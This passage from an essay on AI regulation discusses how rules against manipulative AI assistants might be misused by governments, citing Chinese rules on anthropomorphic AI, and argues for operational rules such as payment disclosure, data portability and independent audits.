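Education raises a similar difficulty, because a tutor can't teach without choosing examples. Adults also don't always want neutrality, and might ask for an assistant that keeps them faithful to their religion, pushes them to exercise or plays a devoted partner. The guidelines leave some room for such choices. For example, they would allow a language course that uses subliminal techniques if it operates openly and users freely agree to it. Children can't make these choices in the same way, so stricter rules for them interfere less with free choice. However, companies may have to check adults' ages to apply those rules.

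The greater danger is that a government could use rules against manipulation to promote its own values. China's education ministry openly wanted schools to give students a "correct value system", and its textbooks changed students' attitudes. The Chinese state now reviews safety assessments of human-like AI. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the public interest among the aims of the new rules, alongside people's legitimate rights. A regulator could cite such broad aims to protect lonely users or to remove unwelcome opinions. Elected governments could misuse similar powers, especially if one agency both defined harmful influence and saw records of private conversations.

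Rules about how an assistant operates carry less of this risk than rules about which values it may encourage. A law could require companies to disclose who pays for recommendations, let users move their data to other services and allow independent audits, without prescribing any view of ambition or religion. Courts and rival researchers could check the auditors' methods, since the choice of what to measure can favour some values. These rules would still allow a company to give millions of people truthful advice that leaned towards one way of life. Auditors could report this slant, but users would have to decide whether they objected to it.
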